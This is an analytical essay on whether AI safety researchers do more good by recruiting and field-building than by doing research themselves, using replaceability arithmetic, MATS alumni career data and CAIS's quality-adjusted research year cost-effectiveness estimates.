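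Replaceability is the same counterfactual problem applied to jobs. William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave the best-known version of the argument in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). He imagines Sophie, who could save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity in a poor country. Because these jobs are competitive, a slightly less efficient doctor would take hers if she turned it down and would save nine, so Sophie's contribution is one life a week.

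MacAskill uses this as one of several arguments for taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary, since the person who would otherwise have had that job would probably give little away. The argument depends heavily on how good the replacement is. Later in the paper, he guesses that half the benefit of a typical graduate's charity job would happen anyway, compared with nine-tenths in Sophie's case. If half were right for Sophie too, she would save five lives a week instead of one.

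80,000 Hours promoted the idea in its early years and then retreated from it. Its 2015 article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* explains that an employer may find nobody else suitable, and that the best candidate is often much better than the next. Even if half of someone's apparent impact would have happened anyway, the other half may be very large. The organisation apologised for sometimes suggesting that a person's direct impact in a job was close to zero, which may have put people off valuable jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours.

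Another reason it gave is that the runner-up is free to work somewhere else. Todd (2012) had already examined this in a thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference*. The simple analysis compares a person with her replacement, but the replacement leaves another job open, which someone else fills, and so on.

Suppose Nina has an offer from a research institute, where she would do one unit of research a year. If she declines, the institute will hire Omar, who would do 0.7. Omar would otherwise work at a smaller institute and do 0.6. Without him, the smaller institute would hire Priya, who would do 0.4 and would otherwise leave AI safety.

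| | Nina takes the post | Nina recruits instead |
|---|---|---|
| Research institute | Nina, 1.0 | Omar, 0.7 |
| Smaller institute | Omar, 0.6 | Priya, 0.4 |
| Total research per year | 1.6 | 1.1 |

A year of recruiting therefore reduces the field's research by 0.5 units. This is half of what Nina would have done herself, but more than the 0.3 units we get by comparing her only with Omar.

The same correction applies to the people she recruits. Suppose her year brings in Sam, who would never have entered the field and will do 0.8 units a year for seven years. He gets a job ahead of another candidate, who would have done 0.6 units a year in it and now leaves AI safety. Sam therefore adds only 0.2 units a year, or 1.4 over the seven years, and the multiplier is 1.4 / 0.5 = 2.8.

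If Nina ignored replacement, she would get 5.6. If she accounted for someone filling her research post but forgot that Sam displaced someone, she would get 11.2. A sceptic who accounted for the person Sam displaced but forgot that someone would fill Nina's post would get 1.4. Anyone who argues that recruiting takes little away from research because researchers are replaceable should therefore expect the recruits to be replaceable too.

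The person Sam displaced might also stay in the field. If she takes a post that would otherwise have stayed empty and does 0.5 units a year there, Sam's arrival adds 0.7 a year and the multiplier rises to 9.8. If she goes to work on climate change instead, the value of hiring Sam depends partly on how much that work is worth. *Replaceability with differing priorities* argues that someone who takes a job another suitable person would have filled may mostly be serving the priorities of the people they displace.

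Recruiters are replaceable as well. If Nina joins an established programme, another applicant would probably have taken her job there, so she adds only the difference between them. Founding a programme that nobody else would have started avoids this problem. Sempere reaches a related conclusion with an example in which three equally good applicants, all otherwise idle, compete for a post worth 100 units. The organisation's Shapley value is 75 and each applicant's is about 8. It is odd to credit the two applicants who are not hired, but the organisation's large share makes sense because creating the post is the scarce contribution when good applicants are plentiful.

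*Replaceability concerns and possible responses* suggests that applicants ask the hiring manager what difference they would make by taking the job. The manager has seen the other applications and will usually know whether the runner-up is nearly as good or whether the post would stay empty.

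## Where recruits end up: research, more recruiting or AI development

Some recruits become recruiters instead of researchers, and others take jobs making AI more powerful, which may do harm. The arithmetic so far has counted every recruit as a researcher.

### When recruiters should stop

Suppose one person recruits two others, who each recruit two more, and so on. After five rounds there are 63 people, 32 of whom joined in the last round. The other 31 have spent their time well if those 32 do research, but if everyone just keeps recruiting, no research gets done. Somebody therefore has to decide when to stop recruiting.

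A simple rule gives the date. Suppose a recruiter brings in b researchers a year, each as good as she is, who would otherwise have stayed out of the field. As in the multiplier formula, d is the delay before they do useful work, and human research stops mattering at time T. If she recruits for a year at time t, her recruits will do b × (T − t − d) years of research. If she did research instead, she would do one year. Recruiting is therefore better as long as

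b × (T − t − d) > 1

and she should switch to research when d + 1/b years are left.

| Researchers gained per year (b) | Delay in years (d) | Switch this long before the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 years |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 years |
| 0.5 | 3 | 5 years |
| 0.1 | 1 | 11 years |

The rule still holds if her recruits can recruit too. Those she brings in just before switching become useful when only 1/b years remain, which is too late for them to start recruiting.

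Stopping late reduces the total research only slightly if the recruits do research themselves. Suppose a recruiter has ten years left, with a b of 0.5 and a d of 1. If she only does research, she produces ten years of it. If she recruits for seven years and then does research for three, she and her recruits produce about 22 years of research. If she never stops recruiting, her recruits still produce about 20. But if they copy her and recruit until the end, the total is zero. What her recruits do therefore matters much more than exactly when she stops.

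Real fields can't follow this rule closely, because nobody knows T. If the end comes after five years instead of ten, the recruiter who planned to stop in year seven is still recruiting. Her recruits will have done about four years of research, whereas she could have done five alone. If she had known the date, she could have got six by recruiting for two years and then switching to research. This uncertainty is another reason for some people to do research all along.

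Recruiters also need time to become researchers. In the ten-year example, switching at the best time gains two years of research over never switching, so two years of retraining would cancel the gain. Someone who has spent a decade running events might need longer, and a research organisation would have to be willing to hire her. In practice, much of the switch has to come from new people choosing research while experienced recruiters keep recruiting.

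Finally, b falls over time, as Carey found with his own friends. Once a recruiter finds only one researcher every ten years, she should be doing research if there are fewer than 11 years left, and she can tell that without knowing the exact date.

### How many recruiters are too many

Toby Ord pointed out that recruits to a cause, unlike recruits to a pyramid scheme, pay nobody. Another difference is that a field can survive without new members. If nobody joined AI safety next year, the existing researchers could carry on, and their results would be just as valuable.

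A steadily growing field always needs some recruiters. If they account for all of its growth, their share of the workforce is the growth rate divided by the number of people each recruiter brings in per year. If the field grows by 21% a year, McAleese's figure, and each recruiter brings in 2.8 people a year, the rough estimate for BlueDot, recruiters need to be only 7.5% of the field, or about one for every 12 researchers.

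One recruiter for every researcher would be a bad sign. If the field grew 21% a year, each recruiter would be adding only 0.42 people a year. If half of those people became recruiters, each recruiter would be adding only 0.21 researchers a year. With a one-year delay, recruiting at that rate is worthwhile only if at least nearly six years remain. A rising ratio of recruiters to researchers would also be a bad sign if the number of researchers were not growing any faster.

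Nobody seems to have counted recruiters separately. The nearest figures, from Kairos and Constellation, are rough estimates of a few thousand researchers and a few hundred generalists. That suggests about one generalist for every ten researchers. The generalists include operations staff and heads of organisations, so the ratio of recruiters to researchers is probably lower still. These figures would have to be wrong by a very large factor for AI safety to resemble a pyramid scheme.

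The ratio may rise, partly by design. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* wrote that field-builders are now redirecting a lot of effort towards policy researchers, operations staff, middle managers and recruiters. Bergal's examples of success already include people in a range of roles. Of the nine people whose career histories she published, four do or lead technical research. The other five are not researchers: two make grants, two have mainly built programmes and events, and one presents videos about AI. She chose the nine by hand, so they are not evidence of what is typical.

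One of the nine is Ryan Kidd, who now directs MATS. During a physics doctorate in Australia he helped run an effective altruism group, then joined the MATS pilot and did research there with John Wentworth as his mentor. He sent one of the organisers a document on how to improve the programme and was invited to help run it. A survey that counts only researchers would record Kidd as a loss, but he has since helped hundreds of people into research.

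Gabriel Wu moved in the opposite direction. Students at Harvard noticed him as a freshman and kept prompting him to apply for things. He attended an interpretability bootcamp, became director of the Harvard AI Safety Student Team when older students graduated, and later joined OpenAI, where he works on alignment. He recruited for a while without giving up research for good. Student groups make this easy because their organisers have to leave after a few years.

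Moves like Wu's last one trouble some critics of field-building because, although he works on safety, his employer is trying to build more powerful AI.

### Recruits who go to work on capabilities

People in AI safety use "capabilities" for work that makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer. A training programme may add to this work by accident, because it teaches skills that AI companies pay well for and introduces its fellows to people who work there. If more capabilities work brings dangerous AI sooner, a recruit who ends up doing it leaves everyone else less time to prepare.

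The best evidence on how often this happens comes from a 2024 MATS survey of alumni from its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Of those alumni, 72 (46%) replied. Among those who replied, 49% said they were working or interning on alignment or control, meaning research on making AI systems share human goals or on keeping them safe even if they don't. Another 29% said they were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% said they were working on capabilities.

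That 1.4% is one person. MATS originally reported 7%, then removed two people who had not completed any of the four programmes. It also left out two more who had completed one but first answered the survey in September 2024. Including them would give three out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS considers that figure misleading because it did not add several other alumni who also answered late.

In the 2026 discussion of Bergal's essay, someone from MATS gave a much less flattering figure, based on data that follow alumni over time, of eight in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. MATS says about 80% of all 446 fellows work in safety or security, so if the ratio applies to the whole group, around 45 are working on capabilities.

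The survey seems to show a ratio of 35:1, or 56:1 with the independent researchers included. Part of the gap comes from the small sample. If the true ratio were 8:1, about four of the 36 people the survey found in the two kinds of job should be in capabilities. It found one, or three with the late replies, and 35:3 is close to 12:1.

Survey nonresponse probably explains some of the remaining gap. More than half of the alumni did not reply, and people who have left AI safety have less reason to answer a survey about it. MATS said in 2024 that it was separately tracing where every alumnus worked, mostly from public information, which would include people who ignore surveys. The 8:1 figure also covers jobs, so it presumably leaves out independent researchers, and it includes later fellows and later career moves. It is therefore the better estimate, although MATS has given only the ratio, not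 the underlying count.

*Where do MATS alumni go*, a newer survey, doesn't help much. Its table puts most respondents at AI safety organisations and most of them at leading AI companies too, without separating the companies' safety staff from their other employees.

Recruits' goals also differ from where they end up. MATS followed a small group who stayed for an extension of its spring 2024 programme. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, another 22% were doing some safety-related work, and 17% had no job yet. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to and did. If the companies had made more offers, the same people could have ended up in quite different jobs.

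### How many capabilities researchers cancel out one safety researcher

Let h be the harm one capabilities researcher does, divided by the good one safety researcher does. A programme that adds S safety researchers and C capabilities researchers does more good than harm if

S > h × C

At MATS's ratio of 8:1, the programme does net harm only if a typical capabilities researcher does more than eight times as much harm as a typical safety researcher does good.

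MATS thinks h is far below that. In 2023, MATS guessed that one more median fellow working on safety was worth 5 to 10 median capabilities researchers, partly because most capabilities researchers work on things like image generation that have little to do with the danger. In 2026, the MATS commenter put the break-even point closer to one safety researcher for every 100 in capabilities, though 1:10 was "not crazy" either. The commenter's ratios mean an h of 0.01 or 0.1. With eight safety researchers for each one in capabilities, the harm would cancel about 0.1% of the benefit if h is 0.01 and about 1% if h is 0.1.

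These are a programme's guesses about its own side effects, but a simple model gives an answer in the same range. Another commenter imagined a world with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If MATS added 500 to each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would improve from 10:1 to 7:1.

The ratio alone does not settle the matter, because the extra capabilities researchers also shorten the time left for safety work. Suppose dangerous AI is ten years away and AI progress speeds up in proportion to the number of people working on it. The 500 extra capabilities researchers would then cut the ten years to about 9.5. In that time, 1,500 safety researchers would do about 14,300 years of work, compared with 10,000 years if MATS had added nobody. To cancel this gain, MATS would have had to add 5,000 capabilities researchers along with its 500 safety researchers.

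The break-even ratio in this model is 1:10, the same as the initial ratio between the two fields, because an extra person matters more in the smaller field. A ratio of 1:100 requires a further assumption, such as that progress depends mainly on computing power and extra researchers hardly speed it up. If 10% more researchers sped up progress by only 3%, the break-even ratio would be about 1:33.

The model measures lost time only as lost safety research. Governments and everyone else would also have less time to prepare, which makes h larger. Someone who thinks most safety research is useless should also use a larger h, because the good that research does is the denominator, and it would be smaller. Even if the two corrections together raised h from the model's 0.1 to 1, a programme with MATS's ratio would still do much more good than harm.

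Both S and C should include only people whose work the programme changed. MATS argued in 2023 that most of its fellows would have gone into AI anyway, since the median fellow was studying for a master's degree or doctorate in a technical subject. If so, few of its alumni in capabilities are there because of MATS. Fellows who would have worked on safety anyway should be excluded too, so the adjustment doesn't automatically favour the programme. One alumnus who answered the 2024 survey probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% confident that the change was for the better.

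Moving someone between capabilities and safety research affects both fields. If MATS persuades a student who was heading for capabilities to do safety research instead, there is one more safety researcher and one fewer capabilities researcher, a benefit of 1 + h. If a committed safety researcher meets people from an AI company through MATS and moves into capabilities, the loss is also 1 + h.

MATS tries to attract people who care about AI safety by discouraging those who only want a job in AI. In 2023 it paid much less than its median fellow could have earned in an industry internship. Applicants had to answer hard questions about AI safety and know the material from an introductory course, and MATS advertised mostly in places that people worried about AI already read. These measures should help, but they can't prevent people from changing their minds when a company makes a good offer.

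### When a safety job helps to build AI

All these ratios depend on which jobs count as safety. In the 2024 survey, alumni on safety teams at AI companies generally said they worked on alignment or control, and a few also selected capabilities. Some critics think many of these jobs should count as capabilities work.

*A rocket interpretability analogy* argues that people who study the insides of AI models may believe they are doing pure safety research while AI companies use their tools to build better products. Commercial incentives favour this kind of safety work, and the essay suggests that these incentives also influence training programmes. A commenter on Bergal's essay described how such work could bring the danger closer without solving it. Methods that make today's models behave well also make them more useful, which speeds up AI development, but the same methods may fail on much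 more capable systems.

If half of the safety jobs in MATS's 8:1 ratio are really like this, the ratio becomes 4:5 and the programme does net harm once h is above 0.8. That threshold is much lower than 8, though still far above MATS's own estimates. To conclude that MATS is harmful, a critic would need to believe, as some people do, both that much of what passes for safety research speeds up AI and that speeding it up is nearly as bad as real safety research is good.

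### Whether to charge field-building with the AI companies

The most serious version of the objection concerns a few unusual people. One commenter on Bergal's essay wrote that, loosely speaking, early efforts to interest people in catastrophic risks led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The commenter thought that if those count, field-building had probably done much more harm than good so far, though it wasn't clear that they should.

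The AI safety field has links to several AI developers. The founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel, who became an important early investor, through a conference run by an institute concerned about advanced AI. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI $30 million. In 2021, researchers who had left OpenAI started Anthropic, saying they wanted to put safety first. According to *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, a critical account of the company, prominent people in AI safety encouraged engineers to apply, and wealthy allies invested. It says Anthropic has since moved from cautious research towards selling its models, including to the military.

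But a critic who counts these companies against field-building has to argue that without it they would have started much later or not at all, and that others would not have built similar systems at about the same time.

Bergal has heard several versions of the argument and doesn't find them persuasive. She replied that if field-building is blamed for the companies, it should also be credited with the whole movement of people trying to prevent catastrophes. She expects the world would be worse off without that movement. AI might have come somewhat later, but she doubts the delay would have been long enough for society to use it well, and people would have faced the risks "more blindly". She judges the movement favourably even after counting large harms such as the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder who had been one of its main donors.

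Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied similarly but with less confidence. He finds it quite plausible, but not obvious, that field-building has been strongly harmful so far. He sees a benefit in having a public record of worrying about AI for a long time and for altruistic reasons. People who want to know what to do about AI now turn to those with that record, and he thinks this may outweigh the harm from speeding AI up.

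Neither of them estimates how much these companies sped up AI, so the dispute about the past is hard to settle. Bergal's argument about the future is stronger. So many people and so much money now go into AI for reasons unrelated to safety that one more programme can hardly speed it up as much as an early investor in DeepMind could.

The history is still a reason to distrust the break-even ratios, because they compare median researchers. For example, a programme might have 100 alumni, of whom 88 work on safety, 11 work on capabilities, and one founds an AI company that speeds up progress as much as 10,000 ordinary capabilities researchers. Even if h is only 0.01, the founder does as much harm as 100 safety researchers do good, so the programme does net harm. An unusually good alumnus, such as the founder of a safety organisation, could instead make the programme's net effect positive. A survey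 of jobs would not capture either effect, because it counts each founder as one person.

Habryka thinks it is a mistake to ask about field-building as a whole. In his view, some programmes are predictably very good for the world and others predictably very bad, partly because the bad ones undermine what the good ones have achieved. He offered a rough way to tell them apart, based on the incentives recruits will face. Bad programmes mostly send people to places that will reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, while good ones put people in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening, and to be accurate about it.

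Habryka's test is based on incentives rather than job titles, so it can give the opposite result to MATS's count. A fellow who joins the safety team at an AI company is a success in MATS's count but may be a failure under Habryka's test, because the employer makes money from more powerful models and the fellow's salary and career depend on the employer. A fellow who joins a government body or an independent research group would pass more easily. Habryka admits that the test is only a short approximation of how he judges programmes, and that individual organisations can turn out very differently from others of their kind.

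People who think safety teams at AI companies do some of the most useful research will reject the test, because it would discourage recruits from working where the most advanced models are. Those who accept it can still support field-building, but should prefer programmes whose alumni mostly work outside AI companies. Donors can ask a programme how many of its alumni work at AI companies, and how many of those work on safety. MATS could answer both questions from the data behind its 8:1 ratio.

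## Whether the field can use more people

A recruit who stays in safety work still adds little if no organization has room for them. Each newcomer also probably adds less than the last, because the field has grown a good deal, but a researcher can't tell from this whether to spend her time recruiting.

Suppose the value of safety research grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, N:

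value = k × ln N

Here k is a constant, so each doubling of the field adds the same amount, and one more researcher adds about k/N. McAleese counted about 600 technical researchers, so the next would add about k/600. In a field of 1,200, the next would add half as much. Counting from a field of one person, the 600 have contributed on average more than six times what the next will add.

But the researcher considering recruiting is one of those 600. The field loses about k/N if she leaves research for a year, and gains about k/N for each year worked by a recruit as good as she is. k/N cancels out of the multiplier, so three recruited years are worth three of her own whether the field has 100 people or 10,000. The same is true of any other curve. Diminishing returns are a reason to look at other causes, where an extra person may achieve more, but they don't favour research over field-building.

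The terms cancel only if she and her recruits work in a field of about the same size. Her year of research would happen now, while the recruits in the earlier example work from the fourth year to the tenth. Suppose the field grows by 21% a year, and the value of a year's research depends on how many people are working that year. The recruits' seven years are then worth only 2.4 years of research today, and the multiplier drops from 3.15 to about 1.1. If the value depends instead on the total research finished before time runs out, timing doesn't matter and the multiplier stays at 3.15. Some field-builders also believe that returns have fallen mostly outside the top tenth of research talent. If they are right, the value of an ordinary recruit has fallen more than that of an excellent researcher.

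### Too few supervisors

A shortage can favour direct research if it stops recruits from working but lets an established researcher continue. In the same example, she does more good by staying in research if fewer than about a third of her recruits find useful work that nobody else would have done.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, a figure from Zurek's own unpublished research. Yet many fellowships also take fewer people than they have room for, possibly because selectors think none of the remaining applicants are good enough. The same person may also apply to several programmes. A low acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that good candidates are left without a place.

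Fellowships seem to be finding the mentors they need. In early 2026, MATS described a typical round as having over 100 fellows and over 50 mentors. That is about two fellows per mentor, down from three in the winter 2023–24 round.

The shortage appears when fellows look for jobs, because an employer has to supervise them for years, while a mentor can help a fellow in spare hours for three months. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that technical organisations lack senior people who can supervise juniors, even when they have the money to hire. A senior researcher can supervise only a few people well, so organisations look for candidates who need almost no supervision. They also trust the word of a colleague who has worked with the candidate more than publications or interviews. At some larger organisations, the obstacle was internal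 limits on headcount.

BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* similarly reports that employers most want people who can lead work independently from the start. Most employers anywhere would like that, so this proves little by itself. Job advertisements are better evidence. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026), a personal project, counted 69 open posts at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. Only about four (6%) were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had a senior title. The sample is small and many jobs are never advertised, but four posts is very few for the 2,000 or more people who may finish research fellowships in 2026.

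An invented example shows how much a shortage of supervisors can reduce the value of recruiting. Suppose 20 supervisors can each take three juniors, and 300 people apply whose ability, measured in units of research, is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If employers pick the best 60, those 60 do 54 units of research. Thirty more applicants with the same spread of ability would raise the total only to about 54.5, because there are still 60 places. One more supervisor would raise it to 56.4, and recruiters would need nearly 200 more applicants to get the same gain. An outstanding recruit is the exception, since someone ten times as able as the best of the 300 would add over nine units even after taking another applicant's place.

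The same shortage means the field loses more when an established researcher leaves. Suppose she supervises three juniors who each do half as much research as she does and could not work without her. If she leaves for a year, the field loses 2.5 years of research instead of one, which reduces a multiplier of 3.15 to 1.26. A new researcher who supervises nobody doesn't have this reason to stay.

Field-builders can respond by producing supervisors. Zurek reports that research managers, who support researchers and keep projects on course, are particularly hard to find, and notes that they can be great at the job without being great researchers. Field-builders can also help employers choose among existing applicants. Some of the people MATS interviewed wanted mentors to write standard evaluations of their fellows. Others suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five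 times as many candidates but would produce less research.

### Missing generalists and founders

Organisations also struggle to hire generalists, the people who run programmes, manage staff and keep organisations working. For example, 80,000 Hours reports that IAPS, an AI policy institute, received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it.

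According to Zurek, many generalist posts attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Organisations can hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but a programme manager usually needs to know it well. Zurek, who also interviewed five senior operations professionals, finds that employers often have to choose between committed juniors and experienced people who don't share the organisation's aims. An organisation without a good head of operations may be unable to take on several more researchers.

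One explanation is that the field has built its training programmes mostly for researchers. Someone who would be excellent at running an organisation may narrowly miss a research fellowship and conclude that they can't contribute to AI safety. Those who do get in make up much of the pool from which organisations choose managers, so many managers may be better at research than at managing. Even Kairos's Pathfinder programme has mostly produced people who want to do research.

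Some people who hire for technical teams prefer to promote researchers to management. They say a researcher can learn to manage on the job, while an experienced manager may never learn enough mathematics to judge which projects deserve priority. This is a good reason for a research team to promote its own members, but it hardly applies to running a conference or a fellowship.

Employers may also be overlooking people. A commenter on Zurek's review said that environmental, labour and religious movements have trained organisers for decades, and suggested that AI safety was looking for talent in the wrong places. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals and 7 people on the hiring side. It reports that one organisation received 670 applications for a single post. One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates a round who appeared ready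 to advance. Yet posts stay open for months, and experienced professionals find it hard to enter the field. Another organisation, however, found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials.

If employers have trouble telling good applicants from bad ones, recruiting more applicants can slow hiring. It also uses up the applicants' time. *New talent is coming to AI safety* calculates that if 500 people each spend four hours applying for a post, they spend 2,000 hours in total, about a year of full-time work. Even if AI wrote nine-tenths of the applications, the genuine applicants would still spend 200 hours.

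The evidence is weakest for founders. Zurek found no solid data showing that AI safety has too few of them, and no incubator that had reported a shortage of promising ones. She guesses that at most a few dozen organisations start each year and that perhaps only a few of them make much difference. She has heard of several organisations that spent a long time looking for a leader, and Bergal says that Constellation was looking for a new chief executive. These anecdotes suggest a shortage of leaders but cannot show how large it is.

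Managers have been in demand for some time. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, a 2024 MATS report based on 31 interviews, found that organisations with 10 to 30 staff prioritised experienced researchers and "amplifiers", the report's term for strong managers and communicators. Ryan Kidd of MATS later told the podcast Into AI Safety that recruiting amplifiers was the "low hanging fruit" of field-building.

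The training programmes are now adapting. MATS (2026) added a track for founders and field-builders in its autumn round. MATS also wants to double its own staff, and has advertised for a recruiting lead whom it expects to fill more than 40 posts a year (*Recruiting Lead*, 2026). It will therefore compete for the same scarce people it has started to train.

Zurek warns that most published information about staffing comes from a few sources, mainly MATS and Coefficient Giving's grantmakers. Employers outside their networks might report different shortages.

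### If money becomes plentiful

Some field-builders expect donations to rise sharply. If Anthropic goes public, employees and early investors who care about AI safety could sell shares and donate the proceeds. In spring 2026, Zurek cited a prediction market that put the chance of a listing by the end of March 2027 at 84%. 80,000 Hours considers a surge of donations plausible but far from guaranteed. It argues that the money would let organisations hire more people, which would make finding and training them more valuable.

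But donations cannot quickly create supervisors. If a junior researcher costs $200,000 a year, an extra $100 million would pay for 500 of them for a year. If each supervisor took on three juniors, the field would need about 167 more supervisors. Organisations could try to recruit some from industry, but AI companies can pay staff millions of dollars, which 80,000 Hours says the safety field cannot match.

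Grantmakers are scarce too. Zurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, and that they already leave promising projects unfunded for lack of time. But they can train colleagues fairly quickly. Longview went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year. A surge of donations would therefore most increase the value of field-building that produces managers, founders and grantmakers, and would do less for an introductory course whose graduates still need supervision.

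### Who should switch

Some of the people who could fill this gap may be taking jobs in research and policy instead. Bergal names Apollo, Redwood, METR, RAND, GovAI, Epoch, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic's safety teams. She thinks many of the people they add as they grow would have more impact as founders or early employees of a top field-building organisation. 80,000 Hours agrees and says leaders throughout the field broadly think many people in direct roles should be field-builders, but it does not say how many leaders it asked.

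Field-building organisations struggle to find qualified applicants, which gives some support to Bergal's claim. But someone who can set the strategy of a new organisation can probably also lead research without supervision, and research employers say they can't find enough people like that. The runner-up for a research job may therefore be much worse than that person. Bergal's claim is also about the next few people to move into field-building, since an organisation can have only a few early employees.

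Shlegeris, as mentioned earlier, does not know how many of these hires have the ability. His uncertainty affects how many people should switch, but one person can still work out how confident she needs to be in her own ability. Suppose that over five years she could do five years' worth of research. If she founds a programme instead, she causes 25 years' worth if she turns out to be good at it and one if she does not. If a is the chance that she is good at it, founding is better when

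25a + (1 − a) > 5

which means a must be more than one in six. The figures are invented, but they show that switching can be worthwhile even for someone who will probably fail.

Bergal says field-building best suits people who are entrepreneurial, socially skilled, good at operations or good at communicating about the subject. Communication matters most for writing and videos, and the other abilities matter more for programmes and events. In her experience, programmes and events can influence careers without being exceptionally good, so a wider range of people can run them. 80,000 Hours quotes its adviser Jake McKinnon: "If you think you'd be good at almost anything, do fieldbuilding."

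Someone who is good at field-building may still be needed more elsewhere. Suppose Lena and Tom can each do research or run a training programme, and we measure the value of both jobs in years of an ordinary researcher's work.

| | Doing research for a year | Running a programme for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lena | 3 | 5 |
| Tom | 1 | 4 |

If there is one research post and one programme to run, Lena should do the research and Tom should run the programme, for a total of 7. Swapping them would give 6. Lena is better than Tom at both jobs, but her advantage is larger in research.

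If a second programme also needs someone to run it and would reach different students, both people should do field-building, for a total of 9. If the two programmes would compete for the same students and achieve a total of only 6, Lena should stay in research. So her best choice depends on whether good field-building opportunities are going unused for lack of people, which Bergal and 80,000 Hours believe is the case.

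These totals leave out career worries, which a commenter on Bergal's essay raised as an obstacle. People worry that field-building is "not a real career" and that they could not return if their project failed. The commenter thinks these worries are mostly wrong, at least for people who are able enough and already work in the field. 80,000 Hours thinks that field-building offers weaker credentials outside AI safety than direct work does, but that it also offers many useful contacts and, in successful projects, quick promotion.

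The commenter suggested that Bergal's team insure people it would like to see try. Anyone who failed and could not find another decent job would receive 2,000 to 5,000 (presumably dollars) a month for up to five years. This would cost at most $300,000 a person, but the commenter expects most people to find work within months. If ten people each needed $5,000 a month for six months, the scheme would cost $300,000 in total, about 0.2% of what the team gave away in 2025. Choosing whom to insure would be the harder part, since the team would have to judge in advance who has the ability that Shlegeris was unsure about.

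### Trying it part-time

Someone can also find out whether she is good at field-building before she gives up research. Take the researcher who could do five years' worth of research in five years, and suppose she has only a one in ten chance of being a good founder. If she leaves at once, she can expect to cause 3.4 years' worth, so she should stay. But suppose she spends one day a week for a year on a small project, learns for certain whether she is good at it, and then chooses. Even if the project itself achieves nothing, her expected total is

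0.8 + (0.1 × 20) + (0.9 × 4) = 6.4

The 0.8 is the research she does in the first year. The 20 is the research she causes in the remaining four years if she is good at field-building, and the 4 is the research she does in those years if she isn't. A real trial would be less reliable, but it could be wrong fairly often and still be worth a day a week.

Many successful projects began as part-time work. Full-time students at Stanford started MATS, and Bergal says people with other jobs have run influential workshops and written widely read pieces. 80,000 Hours suggests mentoring, leading discussions for a course, or organising a talk or a casual dinner.

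These activities test different abilities. Leading a reading group shows whether someone can interest students in AI safety, but not whether she can hire staff, raise money or decide what a programme should do next. A researcher thinking of founding an organisation would learn more by running a weekend workshop with its own budget and a couple of helpers.

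## Attempts to measure recruits and research in one unit

Most of the multiplier examples so far used invented figures. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does research and field-building, commissioned models meant to estimate every term for particular programmes and to express recruiting and research in the same unit. These still seem to be the fullest attempt, although they cover programmes and costs from 2023 and earlier.

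### The quality-adjusted research year

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures everything in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of research done now by a scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (the study of making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). Other work counts for more or less, depending on seven factors.

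| Factor | What counts as 1 | Examples of other values |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 40 hours a week for 50 weeks | 0.5 for half-time work |
| Type of researcher | Research scientist | 10 for a professor, 0.1 for an engineer or PhD student |
| Ability | Average among machine learning researchers | 10 for someone ten times as good |
| Relevance of the topic | Adversarial robustness | 0 for topics that CAIS thinks matter little for safety |
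| Productivity | The researcher's own peak | About 0.5 midway through a PhD |
| Timing | Research done now | 0.8 for research done a year from now |
| Staying in AI | Certain to be in the field still | 0.7 for a 70% chance |

To value a participant's career, the modellers multiply these factors together and add up the result over the 60 years after the programme starts:

QARYs = E × A × ∫ h(t) × r(t) × p(t) × d(t) × s(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = 60

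The modellers hold the type of researcher (E) and her ability (A) fixed. Hours worked (h), relevance (r), productivity (p), the discount for timing (d) and the chance of staying in AI (s) can change from year to year. The modellers apply the formula to the career they expect with the programme and to the career they expect without it, then take the difference. This already accounts for recruits who would have come anyway, so the formula needs no separate term for them.

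The post's first example is a programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates who will graduate in two years and then work for 58 years. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. They would work on adversarial robustness with the programme and on something irrelevant to safety without it. If every other factor is 1, each student is worth 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, and all ten are worth 11.6, or 58 QARYs per $1 million.

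The programme in this example only changes what scientists study, without turning anyone into a scientist. For real programmes, the modellers also estimated how much each one raised a student's chances of pursuing safety research seriously, getting into a top PhD programme and finding a research job.

They applied the method to four programmes for students, and a companion analysis covered three events for professionals. The Atlas Fellowship was a ten-day programme for high-school students. CAIS ran the summer course itself and had already discontinued it. The student group was a composite of expensive, intensive groups like those at Harvard, MIT and Stanford. The three professional events took place at machine learning conferences. In the contest, entrants tried to detect "trojans", hidden flaws that make a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. For comparison, the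 modellers also estimated the effect of paying a scientist for one year, or a PhD student for five, to do research on trojans.

| Use of the money | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Paying a PhD student | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Paying a scientist | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
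| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize contest | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Conference workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
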